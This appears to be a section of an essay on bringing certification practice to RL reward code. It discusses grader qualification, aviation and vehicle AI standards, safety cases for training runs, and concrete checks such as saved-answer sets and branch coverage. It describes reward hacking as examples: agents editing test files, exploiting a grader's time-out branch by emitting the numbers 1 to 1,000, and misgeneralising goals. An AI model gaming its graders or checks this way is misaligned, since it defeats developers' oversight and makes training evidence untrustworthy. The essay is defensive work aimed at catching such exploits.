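Changes in a program's inputs undermine any argument from its good record. If a program has run for time t₀ without failure, the formula t₀ / (t₀ + t) gives the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure, assuming that future inputs resemble past ones. A grader that has scored a million answers correctly may fail on the next thousand because the model that writes them has changed.

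Safety engineers usually make two assumptions that don't hold for reward code. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers assess a system only under specified environmental conditions, and they mostly consider its intended use and leave out adversarial use. An agent in training can have the same effect as an attacker without hostile intent, so graders need methods from computer security as well as from safety engineering.

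Proofs become more valuable under these conditions, because a proof that covers every input holds no matter how training selects the inputs. Its assumptions need protection, however. A contract may include the assumption that the test files haven't changed, but an agent with write access to those files can make it false. Ariane 5 violated an assumption because its trajectory happened to be different, whereas an agent may violate one because doing so increases its reward.

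### Is reward code a development tool?

Reward code, like a compiler or a code generator, shapes the product without running in it. Certifiers already have rules for such tools, and these might also apply to reward code. Under the rail standard, a grader used in training would be a T3 tool because it can introduce errors into the product, while a grader that only evaluates finished systems would be a T2 tool.

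If developers use the same grader for training and evaluation, the evaluation repeats the grader's mistakes from training. A system that learned to write −12 where the answer is 12 because the grader rewarded it will also pass that grader's test. The tool rules are therefore a good reason to evaluate with a different grader, preferably one written by different people.

Certification practice also offers an argument for leaving reward code unqualified. An ordinary compiler needs no qualification because developers test the machine code it produces. If they test the trained system just as thoroughly, those tests should expose a fault in the reward. Imrie and colleagues take roughly this view. They advise developers to assume that they can tell little about overall behaviour from the reward beyond whether the agent is learning, and they have a separate team test the trained system.

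Their results show how hard such testing is. In the developers' own tests, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.2 per cent of 1,000 trials, just above the required 60 per cent. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would do at least as well in nearly a quarter of such tests. The vehicle spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, but the requirement is a limit of 20 such steps in every mission, and the average does not show that every mission stays within it.

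The verification team also ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, over the limit, and the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent. The fall in the success rate is small enough to be chance, but Imrie and colleagues count both results as failing the requirements and recommend going back to the training and test plans. The targeted trials found these problems because somebody guessed where the vehicle would struggle, and guessing well is much harder for a language model with millions of possible tasks.

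More basically, the comparison with a code generator fails because a trained policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) is not a translation of its reward. A generator's output means the same as its input, so developers can run the model and the generated code on the same cases and compare the results. A reward measures how good a result is, and training searches for actions that lead to good results, but it may stop before it finds the best ones. There is therefore no equivalent of CompCert's theorem, in which the source program determines what the compiled program may do.

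A correct reward and a perfect training score don't determine what a policy pursues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right, even when the coin was moved to the left. Fetching the coin and running right earn the same reward whenever the coin is at the right-hand end, so no review of the reward code could have revealed which one the agent had learned.

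Evidence for the sixth premise must therefore come from the training data and from tests in new situations. Placing the coin at random would have distinguished the two policies. Imrie and colleagues do something similar, placing the goal, the obstacle and the unsafe zones at random in each episode. But training can vary only the features that someone thinks to vary.

When a supplier corrects a code generator, its customers can generate their code again within minutes, but correcting a reward function doesn't change a policy that has already learned from the faulty version. The developers have to return to a copy of the policy saved before the fault appeared and train again, or try to train the bad behaviour away. Either option requires a record of which version of the reward code was in use at each stage of training.

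### What the standards for learned systems cover

Aviation regulators are working on rules for learned systems but have left reinforcement learning for later. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency expects to extend the framework to reinforcement learning in future. The first proposal therefore has no rules for the reward function used to train, for example, an aircraft's brake controller by reinforcement learning.

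EASA's framework has four parts, including "learning assurance" and the mitigation of safety risks. The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes them in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, where it judges the existing certification specifications inadequate for machine learning systems.

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its planned standard for machine learning is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Neither body seems to have published the standard yet, so developers can't rely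 on it for requirements on rewards or loss functions (the measures of a model's errors that training minimises).

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI systems in vehicles. A reward function helps train a model but is not installed in the vehicle, so the specification can apply to it only through that model.

Reward functions get more attention in the AMLAS method, though it is guidance from researchers and has no legal force. The original version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), sets out six stages for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues adapt the stages to reinforcement learning, and they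 consider it paramount that developers record the reward function and any separate cost function in the development log. But they include no separate step in which somebody checks the reward code against the requirements. Such a step might have caught the wrong sign in their own formula.

### Safety cases for training runs

The most direct proposal is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

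Several of the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* concern rewards. Under them, developers should review training data both by hand and with AI agents, and tune graders to penalise models that exploit the training environment. Automated graders should also not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Flow analysis could enforce this last guideline, because it restricts what the reward may depend on. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

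The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines further points, such as analysing earlier runs, recording dissenting views and being able to roll a model back. His outline does not cover the language developers use for graders or how much of the grader code their tests exercise. He doubts the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but considers it far better than current practice.

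OpenAI has since begun to apply the idea. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage, and that these requirements slow down releases. This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and no outside standard defines when a safety case is good enough. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute announces work on practices that could later inform formal standards, though it does not seek to make them mandatory.

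In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can work for AI models at all. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects unprincipled judgements and strong pressure to continue, so companies would carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. He also objects that a check before deployment may come too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply during training.

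I think his first objection is right about whole models but mostly wrong about reward code. Developers can argue convincingly that a grader receives only the final answer, or that no episode's reward exceeds 15. But these claims support only a few of the premises, and a safety case that presented the claims as evidence of what the model will do in new situations would deserve his criticism.

### Practices that developers could adopt now

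Several certification practices need no new standard, and independent review is the best established of them. In AMLAS-RL, developers cannot see the verification team's plan while they build the system, so they can't fit the reward to the tests. OpenAI's version relies more on management. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. However, they and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model.

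OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to spend four months with a team of six examining four claims. The first is that training did not reward subversion. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code and training data. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

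Change control would probably have helped with the graders that read models' reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller of two such errors in the training of Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well the company can monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it is working on better internal processes.

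A simple process would be to keep a set of saved answers with agreed scores, rescore them after every change to the reward code, and have someone explain each score that changes. The set should include pairs that differ only in the model's reasoning, to detect whether the reasoning has started to affect the score.

If a model has been used as a grader, its mistakes may have spread to other models. According to IT之家, the OpenAI guidelines therefore recommend that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any grading or data generation. Certified projects need similar records for their tools, because a fault in a compiler may affect every product built with it.

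Branch coverage would help find grader code that no test has run. Suppose a mathematics grader uses an algebra program to compare answers but, if the program times out, accepts any text that contains the right number. A model might learn in training to write something too complicated for the program, followed by all the numbers from 1 to 1,000. If no test triggers the time-out, a coverage report lists that branch as untested.

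Developers can keep measuring coverage during training, where it is more informative than it would be for a brake controller. If the share of answers that reach the time-out branch climbs from 0.1 to 30 per cent, the model has probably found a way to exploit that branch. Coverage won't reveal that a grader ignores minus signs, because that mistake involves no unusual branch.

The time-out branch is also a good candidate for a recorded deviation. The developers may have a sound reason to keep it, such as an algebra program that sometimes fails on correct answers. The record would state the reason, the alternatives they considered and a limit, such as stopping training if more than 1 per cent of answers take this branch. MISRA's deviation records also contain conditions, but in reward code a program can check the condition continuously.

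How much evidence a project needs should depend on the possible harm. A compiler can't hurt anyone while it runs, so its integrity level follows from the product. A capable AI system may do damage during training. OpenAI therefore grades its controls by the model's capability, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Its strictest security rules apply to its Astra models and other work related to hacking, and its monitoring rules cover all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. A scale for reward code might look like this:

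| What the system could do, in training or in use | Evidence for the reward code |
|---|---|
| Little harm, such as a game-playing agent without network access | Range checks and a set of saved answers |
| Moderate harm, such as a programming assistant whose work people review | Also branch coverage, deviation records and review by a second developer |
| Severe harm, such as a vehicle controller or a model capable of serious cyberattacks | Also separate requirements, an independent team and proofs for the reward core |

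The time needed for independent review depends largely on how often the rewards change. Suppose a company has 200 graders and changes each one every two weeks. If an independent reviewer spends two hours on each of the 100 changes a week, the reviews take up five full-time jobs. If only ten of those changes affect the shared core, and the saved answers are enough to check the rest, the reviews take up half a full-time job. The restricted core therefore reduces review time as well as making proofs possible.

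Nobody seems to have published figures on the time or money such reviews take, and the nearest figures concern other safeguards. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and that tighter security has caused significant costs and delays to research. Rerunning saved answers takes little computing by comparison. At two seconds per answer, 1,000 answers take about 33 minutes on a single processor. Independent reviews will be harder to fit in, because a researcher who wants to try five versions of a reward in an afternoon can't wait for a reviewer each time. The researcher could try them on a small model without a review, provided that the version for the large training run gets one.
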